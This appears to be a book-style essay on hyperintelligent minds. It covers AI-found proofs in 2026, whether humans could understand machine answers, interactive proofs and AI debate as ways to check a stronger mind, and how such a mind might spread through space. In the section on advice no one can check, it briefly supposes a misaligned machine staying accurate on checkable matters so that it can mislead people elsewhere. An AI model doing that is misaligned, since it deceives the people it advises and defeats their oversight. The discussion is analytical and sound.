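Mathematics is where more intelligence seems most likely to help, because it needs no experiments. Two results from 2026 support this. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry connected with a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that prominent mathematicians verified the proof. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that several independent mathematicians have confirmed the counterexample.

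On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the equations that describe a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company said its system had proved that they can, and it published a version of the proof in Lean. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof is about a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, which is one of the forms in which the institute states the problem. The article also reports that OpenAI ran as many as 10,000 AI agents at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars, and that they worked on all six of the institute's open problems and solved one.

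It is unclear how much the system found by itself. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using tools from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported on the resulting dispute. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's unpublished work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

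On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts. Someone still has to read the ones without Lean proofs before mathematicians can rely on them.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and no one yet fully understands it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof a day later. They ran several independent checking programs on an exported copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. They also confirmed that the statement proved was the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean cannot check itself. In December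 the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Other claims were less secure. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge also posted a proof that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* pointed out that the argument depends on a numerical certificate the pair had not yet released. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that certain theories of particle physics are mathematically sound. That proof was also awaiting review, by a group under the physicist David Gross. If correct, it would show that the theories are consistent but not that they describe nature.

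Experts badly misjudged how soon the Riemann proof would come. Zvi Mowshowitz collected their predictions in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested perhaps 2050. A week before it, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. Afterwards, a betting market gave a chance of over 50% that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz thought this was an overreaction. Still, people's long failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that a machine will fail too.

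These successes are strong evidence about problems that need only a new idea and have answers a computer can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to work on anything with a definite test, including the design of better AI. Some evidence supports this. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the circuits of production chips, two tasks where a program can measure each attempt. They also mention systems that propose new uses for existing drugs, but those proposals have to be tested on patients, which takes months or years.

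### Problems that may not need more intelligence

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, questions whether a superintelligence would solve humanity's major problems in time to matter. It responds to claims that such a machine would fix the climate and discover all of physics, and to a proposal to accept more emissions now to build it sooner. The chapter argues that a mind with every possible mental ability might need so much computation that its answers would come too late, so a useful machine would have to be more limited and understand human circumstances. It adds that those who promise such a machine rarely explain how its abilities would end poverty or global warming.

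The chapter also doubts that skill with language will turn into scientific creativity, a doubt that is harder to maintain after the proofs of 2026. But its complaint about missing explanations is fair and could go further, because a lack of intelligence may not be why the major problems persist. People have known for decades that burning less coal, oil and gas would slow global warming. An effective polio vaccine has existed since 1955, yet seventy years later the disease was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where conflict and distrust kept vaccinators away from some children.

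The best reply is that a good enough invention can reduce how much agreement is needed to solve a problem. Cutting emissions is politically difficult mainly because it costs money. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s, and many people who had no interest in the climate then bought them to save on electricity. A polio vaccine that spread harmlessly from person to person would need far fewer vaccinators, though it would also reach people who hadn't consented to it. This supports Bostrom's view that brain power is the main limit, because the political obstacle may exist only while the technical solution is expensive or awkward.

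The reply does not work when people want incompatible things. If two countries each want sole control of the same city, neither cheaper energy nor a deeper understanding of history will settle the matter. A hyperintelligent mediator might find a compromise that both could accept. It might also be able to talk one side into giving up, since Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be extremely good at persuasion and manipulation. That would end the dispute, but the losing side might have given up something it had good reason to want.

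## Whether people could understand the answers

Computers have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no one fully understands it. A hyperintelligent mind would presumably produce many more answers like that. People might fail to understand them for quite different reasons:

- An answer may be too long. Each step is simple, but no one lives long enough to read them all.
- An answer may use concepts that people lack but could learn, as a medieval merchant could have learned calculus from a good teacher.
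- An answer may need concepts that a human brain cannot form, however long or well someone teaches it.

Computers can help people work through long answers, and good teaching can help them learn unfamiliar concepts. Neither would help with a concept the human brain cannot form, and philosophers disagree about whether such concepts exist.

### Proofs too long to read

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer, which is no. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824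 but not up to 7,825.

There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour that many numbers, so no computer could try them one by one. Heule's program split the problem into a million cases, split each of those again, and used logic to rule out huge blocks of colourings at once. It took about two days on 800 processor cores, and its proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading 25 characters a second without stopping would need about 250,000 years to read it.

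People can follow one small part of the argument. Every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour and gives 625 and 7,800 the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. But no one can explain why those four numbers must be coloured this way, except by pointing out that the program ruled out every alternative.

Marijn Heule and colleagues conceded that, to a human reader, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information". In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025), Heule recalled that the mathematician Timothy Gowers called this one the most disgusting proof ever. Heule replied that mathematicians overvalue understanding and undervalue trust. No mathematician understands all of mathematics, so mathematicians already build on results that other people have checked.

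Heule is right about how mathematicians decide what is true, but understanding also helps them solve the next problem. The philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad says in Nautilus' *The Elegance of a Stupid Question* that mathematicians want a proof to give them something to take away. The 200-terabyte proof for two colours offers little of that. No one knows whether three colours would be enough to avoid single-coloured triples for ever, and the proof doesn't provide a method for finding out.

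A long proof is sometimes followed by a shorter one. In 2014 two computer scientists used a computer to settle one case of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, with a proof of about 13 gigabytes. A year later Terence Tao proved the whole conjecture in a paper that people can read. Programs can also help to shorten machine-made results. In *Brute trust*, Heule (2018) described using proof-checking tools to find a network of just 553 points showing that a certain colouring of the plane needs at least five colours. Heule thought the network was still hard for people to comprehend, but a step towards understanding why five colours are needed.

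Some true statements may have no short proof. Heule and colleagues thought it possible that the triples result holds for any number of colours, but that each number needs its own proof, and that these proofs grow too quickly for any single proof to cover them all. A hyperintelligent mind could read much longer proofs than people can, but it would not find a simple reason if none existed.

The Riemann proof, at 17 million lines, is more manageable. At five seconds a line, one person working eight hours a day could read it in about eight years, and a hundred people could divide it up and finish in a month. That would be a start, though none of them would understand the whole proof from it.

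### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers have used chess to test whether people can learn concepts that a machine discovered. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

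The researchers represented each concept as a pattern of activity in AlphaZero's neural network that accompanied choosing one plan over others. They kept only patterns that contained something absent when the network processed human games. They then discarded any concept that another AI system couldn't learn from examples. For each remaining concept, they picked positions that illustrated it well and turned them into puzzles.

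Each grandmaster first attempted 12 or 16 puzzles covering three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations, before attempting the same number of new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and puzzle totals that Schut and colleagues report.

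| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

All four improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players' comments are better evidence that they learned something. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then moved the bishop back. The weakness allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later, although the sacrifice brought no immediate attack. The grandmaster had chosen the natural developing move instead, but called AlphaZero's idea clever and explained why it worked.

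The teaching sometimes failed. One player studied a concept that involved valuing space and active pieces over material. This player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar puzzle afterwards. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that players may have fallen back on old habits even when they had learned the concept.

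The study shows that people can learn some machine-discovered concepts, at least if they are among the best players in the world. It cannot show that people could learn all of them, because the researchers had already removed the concepts that another AI system couldn't learn. But the grandmasters had only a few examples and no explanation in words. A hyperintelligent mind might teach far better, because it could find out what each student had misunderstood and plan the next lesson around that.

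### The case for concepts we cannot form

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument that people can never grasp some concepts. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), he called a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. The limit must come from the mind itself. People's inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe is not cognitive closure, because no other mind in the same place could observe it either.

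McGinn thought that people cannot understand whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We learn about feelings by introspection and about brain tissue and signals through the senses, and neither source reveals what the other does. He doubted that either one, or any theory built on it, could supply a concept that connects consciousness to the brain. He thought the connection was natural, though, and that a different type of mind might find it easy to explain.

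Comparisons with animals make it seem plausible that some answers would be beyond human understanding. A dog will never understand electrons, and the human brain is also a product of evolution, so it would be odd if it had no such limits. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that dogs aren't puzzled by electrons because they can't ask what electrons are, whereas people have long asked how the brain produces consciousness. If people can ask a question, they may eventually be able to answer it.

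Dennett's reply leaves open the possibility that there are questions no human could ask. The philosopher Adam Morton explored this in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. In his example, a week-old puppy is content when a vet bottle-feeds it cow's milk, because it cannot tell this apart from being fed by its mother. Morton imagined that physicists might one day be just as content with a theory of dark matter that passed every test but was false, because finding the error would require distinctions that people cannot draw. He called the ability to tell possibilities apart "asking power", as distinct from "answering power", and guessed that the two tend to grow together. If so, a hyperintelligent mind might be as puzzled as we are, but by questions that would never occur to us.

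Morton thought that we might not even recognise a mind as far above us as we are above ants. If the gap were smaller, we might know that it was thinking without knowing what it thought. He felt this way about some mathematicians. A five-year-old who hears adults discuss a mortgage is in the same position, but she will be able to understand them when she is older.

The physicist David Wolpert makes a more general case in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should produce only as much intelligence as helps an animal survive and reproduce. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that were enough to understand everything. Computer scientists also rank kinds of machines so that each kind can do things that the kinds below it cannot. For example, a machine with unlimited memory can check whether the brackets match in an expression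 of any length, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot do. Wolpert sees no good reason to think that human minds are at the top of any such ranking. He also observes that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, which may be a limit of ours rather than of reality.

The argument from evolution is the strongest of these, but it shows only that we should not be surprised to find limits to what we can understand. The argument from mathematics has little bearing on most hyperintelligent minds, because a mind that runs on an ordinary digital computer also works with finite strings of symbols. If such strings cannot express some part of reality, the machine could neither understand it nor explain it to us.

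### Whether a limited brain means a closed mind

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) argues that McGinn confused two meanings of "understand", which are having a true and coherent theory of something and finding a theory intuitive. People once found it obvious that the Sun moves around the Earth, and they were wrong. No one can picture a particle in two places at once, but physicists can use quantum mechanics to make very accurate predictions.

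Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's examples show at most that the link between brain and mind will always seem bewildering, and that scientists might find the true theory anyway. They claim only to have shown that this argument for limits on human understanding fails, not that people can understand everything. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) also rejects the inference from a limited brain to a limited range of knowledge, because people also think with writing, diagrams, instruments and one another.

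But a true theory can be more or less useful to the people who have it. A physicist who can't picture a quantum particle still knows when the equations apply, which parts matter and how to adapt them to a new experiment. Someone who had only a machine's printout and couldn't connect its terms to anything else would have a true theory but wouldn't understand it in either sense.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

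David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), went much further and claimed that there is nothing any mind can understand that people can't. He called people "universal explainers". His case relies on the theory of computation, and it can be set out in four steps:

1. A universal computer, given enough time and memory, can simulate any physical system.
2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any program, so people are universal too.
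3. Any other mind is a physical system, so a person could carry out all of its thinking.
4. Therefore nothing another mind understands is beyond people, except for lack of speed or memory.

If Deutsch is right, quality superintelligence could come only from more speed and memory, and people can already add to both by using computers. On his argument, the comparison with dogs might also mislead us. A dog is not universal, because it cannot follow written instructions, and according to Deutsch no mind can reach a level higher than universality.

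The first three steps are plausible if the laws of physics are computable, as most physicists expect, but the fourth is a problem. A patient ten-year-old could follow printed instructions for calculating the orbit of Mercury from general relativity, using only arithmetic, and get the right answer without learning anything about curved space. Similarly, someone who carried out a hyperintelligent mind's program by hand would reproduce its thoughts on paper without having them. John Searle used a similar example to argue that no program understands anything. Even if the whole system of person, paper and rules does understand, the person still doesn't.

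Deutsch could reply that the child can learn general relativity properly later on, and that people have always managed to learn difficult ideas eventually. They do it partly by grouping items together. Most people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once, but a chess player sees a castled king and its pawns as one item, and a mathematician treats a page of algebra as one operation. If every explanation can be broken into small enough groups, people can learn anything in time. It does not follow from the theory of computation that this is always possible. The reason why the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be coloured in the required way may have no natural parts, since no one has found any.

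Human history can't settle the question either, because it contains only ideas that somebody managed to grasp. The steady growth of science is some evidence for Deutsch, since there was no obvious reason to expect brains that evolved for life on the savanna to handle quantum mechanics. That growth is weaker evidence about ideas that only a much larger mind would need.

In practice, speed and memory might matter as much as a difference in kind. A person working by hand at one operation per second would take about 3 × 10³⁴ years to reproduce one second of a Matrioshka brain's activity. A faster mind could summarise its conclusions, and most of its operations would probably not matter to the explanation. But if the shortest explanation a person could follow took a thousand years to learn, no one with a human lifespan would understand it, even if Deutsch were right in principle.

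### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes know that an answer is correct without understanding it. The clearest example comes from comparing networks, which mathematicians call graphs. Two graphs are the same if renaming the points of one turns it into the other, so listing the new names is enough to prove that they are the same. Proving that two graphs are different is harder, because no one knows a method that gives a short proof for every such pair.

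In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to do it by conversation. It involves a powerful prover, whom no one needs to trust, and a checker with very limited computing power. Suppose that graph A is a ring of six points and graph B is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six links, and every point has two links. The prover claims that they are different, and the checker tests the claim as follows:

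1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The checker renames the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover. It might be the list 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5, 5–2.
3. The prover has to say which graph the checker chose. Here the points 1, 4 and 6 link only to one another, so the answer is B.

If the graphs are different, a strong enough prover will always answer correctly. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so even a hyperintelligent prover can only guess, and it will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, and 30 times about one in a billion. If the graphs had six points, the checker could compare them directly, but the method works just as well with a million. At the end, the checker is almost certain that the graphs are different but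 may not know how they differ.

Computer scientists later showed that such conversations can do far more. In 1990 Lance Fortnow and three colleagues found a way to check enormous sums. Suppose the prover claims that a certain formula with 100 variables, added up over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1, comes to a particular total. The sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 10³⁰. El Capitan would need tens of thousands of years to add them up, but the checker can deal with one variable at a time:

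1. The prover sends a short formula containing only the first variable, and claims that it gives the sum over all the others.
2. The checker sets this variable to 0, then to 1, and makes sure that the two results add up to the claimed total.
3. The checker picks a random number for the variable and calculates the short formula's value there. The prover must now defend that value in the same way, using the second variable.

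After 100 rounds every variable has a number, and the checker can calculate the original formula once and compare. A prover who began with a false total must send a false short formula to get through step 2. The false formula and the true one can agree at only a few points, so a random number will almost certainly leave the prover with another false value to defend. If no variable appears to a higher power than 10, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number near 10¹⁸, the chance that a lie survives all 100 rounds is at most

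100 × 10 / 10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹⁵.

A logical problem can be turned into a sum of this kind by writing "true" as 1, "false" as 0 and "and" as multiplication. The total is the number of solutions.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method and proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a checker can verify by questioning a prover in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It includes everything in NP and probably much more. One problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Reversi on a board of any given size. A complete winning strategy would need a reply to every possible line of play, which might fill more pages than there are atoms in the galaxy. Yet a prover that knew the answer could convince a person with an ordinary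 computer in a conversation of reasonable length.

The theorem is good news for people dealing with a much stronger mind, because the checker does not need to trust the prover or match its ability. It also implies that a checker who questions a single prover cannot verify answers to problems outside PSPACE, whatever the prover knows.

### Advice that no one can check

These methods only work on claims with an exact formal statement. People also have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they cared about, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. This was easy for the Pythagorean triples problem because the program that translated it into logic was only 19 lines long. Anyone who could read code could check the program in a few minutes and leave the 200-terabyte proof to a machine.

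Suppose that a hyperintelligent mind advised a country to replace its parliament with a different institution, saying that people would be better off. "Better off" has no formal definition to check a proof against. The country could write one, perhaps in terms of income, health and lifespan, and the machine could prove that its plan would score well. But the definition would have to be far longer than 19 lines, and people would disagree about whether it left out something important, such as freedom. The proof would not address that ethical dispute.

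People can sometimes test advice without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone discovered how it reduces pain, because patients could tell that it worked. Similarly, a government could test a new tax in one city without understanding why it works. Trials are much less useful for a decision that no one can reverse, or whose effects take a century to appear. They also can't show that a goal is worth having. If the machine claimed that some common practice was deeply wrong, for reasons that used a concept people couldn't form, they couldn't use an experiment to decide whether to believe it.

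If the machine had been right about a thousand things that people could check, they might reasonably trust it about something they couldn't. But a machine can be right about bridges and medicines and still have different values from the people it advises. One that wanted to mislead them would have a reason to be accurate whenever they could check.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Each would try to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge would only have to decide a series of small disputes. In an idealised version, the judge can reach correct answers to every problem in PSPACE. Debate might also help with informal questions, where a flaw may be easier to recognise than to find. It would help less if the dispute depended on a concept the judge couldn't form, or if one debater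 was much better at persuading people than at being right.

### What human science might become

Ted Chiang's "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a very short story published in *Nature* in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. No one has sent the journal original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose minds were enhanced before birth, now make all the discoveries. They share their results directly from brain to brain, so ordinary people get at best a second-hand account in human language.

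Many human scientists in the story have left the profession, and those who remain interpret the metahumans' work. Some study metahuman writings, as scholars study ancient texts. Others take metahuman devices apart to find out how they work. The editorial admits that some people consider this a waste of time, but it argues that understanding something is worthwhile even if someone else understood it first.

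Some mathematicians were already doing similar work in 2026. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis so that others could follow it, and many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had Lean proofs before anyone had read them closely. The concepts in those cases were human or close to it. In Chiang's story the gap is wider, and the interpreters can't be sure they have understood what they are reading. The grandmasters could at least test their understanding of AlphaZero's ideas on new positions. Similarly, an interpreter of hyperintelligent science could use a theory to predict a result, then check whether the prediction was correct.

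The editorial also suggests that human researchers might use what they learn to develop a treatment that would gradually raise an adult's intelligence to the metahuman level. Cognitive closure, if it exists, limits a type of mind, so people might escape it by changing the type of mind they have. Someone who had taken the treatment would have experienced both human and metahuman thinking, but she might still be unable to put many of her new thoughts into words her old friends would understand.

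## Why and how such a mind would spread through space

A hyperintelligent mind would not have to leave the solar system to think, since the Sun alone could power far more computation than all human brains combined. We should expect it to spread only if it would have a reason to want more than one star and a way to reach the others.

### Reasons to spread

The most general reason for such a mind to spread is that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). A machine that wanted to prove theorems could prove more of them with additional computers powered by a second star. One that wanted to protect a single forest could use extra resources for guards and repairs. We could therefore expect a mind to gather resources even if we didn't know its goal.

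The argument is weaker for distant resources. Computers around a star 1,000 light years away can't contribute to a decision due this century. Distant matter is most useful to a mind that cares about a total across the universe, such as the number of happy lives. A mind that cared only about one forest would have little use for another galaxy, except to keep a rival from using it.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that a civilisation containing groups with different aims will probably spread if even one group is able and willing to do so. Some groups might want to explore, and others to escape from a stronger power. Because space is expanding, no pursuer could ever catch a group that left fast enough. A ruling power might prevent such escapes by sending its own probes everywhere first, even if it had no use for the galaxies. Civilisations that feared one another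 could decide to do the same.

Most of these motives come from disagreement, so they apply less to a single coherent mind. But such a mind might fear rivals it had not met, and settling many stars would protect it from a nearby supernova.

### Lives lost by waiting

Some people think there is also a moral reason to spread. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that it contains 10¹³ stars, that a computer built around each could perform 10⁴² operations per second (Bradbury's figure for a Matrioshka brain), and that simulating a person requires at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸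 lives, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹ per second. If people instead had biological bodies and each star supported ten billion of them, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while a catastrophe that stopped people from ever spreading would lose all of them. Reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

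The calculation matters only if failing to create a happy person is a loss. Many philosophers deny this, because no one exists to miss the life. Bostrom also considered a view on which our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Someone who held this view would still want to avoid extinction, but would have more reason to hurry. People alive today could benefit from settling space only if technology advanced fast enough to keep them alive until then. A machine would act on either view only if it shared the values behind it.

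### Moravec and the Cosmists

Bostrom was concerned with the lives that spreading would make possible, while the roboticist Hans Moravec thought creating greater minds was worthwhile in itself. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit human culture and outgrow their makers. In *Robot* (1999), he imagined these descendants turning the matter they found in space into computers, forming a bubble of thinking matter that expanded at nearly the speed of light. Meanwhile, people would live in comfortable retirement on Earth.

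Hugo de Garis, who worked on hardware for artificial brains, expected people to fight over whether to build such machines. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he called them artilects, short for "artificial intellects", and thought they could be trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people. He divided people into Cosmists, who see building artilects as humanity's destiny, and Terrans, who think no one has the right to risk artilects exterminating us. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists but also meant the book as a warning.

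De Garis based his forecast on how much each side would have at stake. Terrans would believe that Cosmists were risking the life of everyone on Earth, so they might think it right to kill millions to stop them. The Terrans would have to attack before the Cosmists finished building the machines, and the Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves. He predicted a war late in the twenty-first century that would kill billions.

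The reasoning about striking first is plausible if both sides are certain of their beliefs and neither trusts the other. But the same reasoning implies that the United States and the Soviet Union would have fought a nuclear war. Each saw the other as a threat to its survival, yet they aimed nuclear weapons at each other for four decades without using them. De Garis also predicted billions of deaths partly by extrapolating from the rising tolls of earlier wars, but no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

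The Cosmists also need to assume that a greater mind is valuable whatever it does. It would be strange if humanity's purpose were to create a mind that filled the galaxy with computers to look for larger and larger prime numbers.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how a civilisation could send a machine to every galaxy within its reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task that can be done. Nature already has small machines that build large ones. For example, an acorn weighing one gram can grow into an oak that makes more acorns.

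The plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet, throw the material into space and make it into solar collectors, which beam more power back. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that:

- the collectors deliver a third of the energy that reaches them;
- a tenth of the delivered energy goes into lifting material off the planet;
- half of Mercury is suitable for making collectors;
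- each load takes five years to become working collectors in orbit.

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, about as much as the Sun radiates in 80 minutes. On these assumptions, the first square kilometre of panels alone would need about 190 trillion years to supply that much. But new panels speed up the mining, which produces more panels, so dismantling the whole planet would take only 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years.

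The result is a Dyson swarm of thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto engines. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would make a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The mirrors could be much thinner.

### Probes to every galaxy

Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build other things from the rock it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg guessed that a replicator could weigh 30 grams, including its AI. Their upper limit was 500 tons, the mass of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 and that would have needed 500 years to copy itself.

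A fixed launcher near the Sun would accelerate the probes, so a probe would need a rocket only to slow down when it arrived. The mass of the rocket follows from the equation

Δv = c tanh(u ln(m₀/m₁)).

Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, and u is the exhaust speed as a fraction of c. The probe's mass is m₀ at launch and m₁ after the rocket has burned its fuel. Because tanh never exceeds 1, Δv stays below c. For a fission rocket, u is about 0.04. A probe with such a rocket would need to weigh about 31 tons to stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light, and would have to be more massive than Jupiter to stop it from 99% of the speed of light.

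Faster probes therefore need better fuel. The table gives the four cases that Armstrong and Sandberg considered.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
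| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The launch time is how long the swarm would have to spend all its power on launching probes, if the launcher wasted half the energy. The six hours in the title are the launch time for fusion probes, the slowest case with small replicators. A civilisation could instead use a thousandth of its power for 250 days. Probes with no rocket would rely on the expansion of space to slow them down relative to the galaxies around them. This happens gradually, so it would slow them enough only on trips to very distant targets.

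On arriving in a galaxy, a replicator would build a swarm around one star and launch probes to the galaxy's other stars. Because every probe flies straight to its target, two or three generations would be enough to settle nearly every reachable star.

### The weakest assumptions

Armstrong and Sandberg considered the amount of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets to be the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram would release as much energy as a grenade. The number of probes to launch so that, on average, one arrives is

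R = exp(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the area the probe presents to the dust, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For an area of one square centimetre and the most distant targets, R is about 31. Armstrong and Sandberg rounded this up to 40 to guarantee that one would arrive. It is not a guarantee, because with 40 probes about a quarter of the most distant galaxies would still get none.

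A larger error in ρ would be much worse, because ρ is in the exponent. Ten times as much dust would raise R from 31 to more than 700 trillion. The assumed cross-section of one square centimetre is also hard to believe for the heavier probes. Even if its fuel were as dense as water, a 15-ton probe that narrow would be 150 kilometres long. A probe of ordinary proportions would be a much bigger target, so it would need protection such as the disposable shield flying ahead of it that Armstrong and Sandberg mention but leave out of their calculations.

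The rockets are similarly sensitive. If the fission rocket's exhaust were 10% slower than planned, the probe would have to be almost five times as heavy at launch. A coilgun could launch the probe with a long row of electromagnets, but the row would have to be about 1.4 million kilometres long, more than three times the distance to the Moon, to bring the probe to half the speed of light, even at a million times Earth's gravity. Lasers or particle beams could push the probe without such a structure.

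Using heavier replicators would delay the spread very little. A 500-ton replicator is about 17 million times as heavy as a 30-gram one, but launching the heavy ones would still take less than 12,000 years, which is short compared with journeys of billions of years. The plan would fail if no replicator could still work after so long in space, and no one has yet built a machine of any size that can copy itself from raw rock.

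### The affectable universe

Most of the galaxies we can see are already out of reach, even for light. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and in the far future the distances between them should double about every 12 billion years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that a signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach places up to 16.5 billion light years away today. This region, which he called the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe.

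Astronomers usually describe the same boundary as the farthest distance from which light emitted now could ever reach us. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts it at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning that light now arriving from a galaxy there has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most galaxies in pictures like the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of a tiny patch of sky, are beyond it.

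The boundary moves inwards by about one light year each year, and about three galaxies a year pass out of reach. Ord worked out how much a civilisation would lose by setting out later:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of our Local Group |

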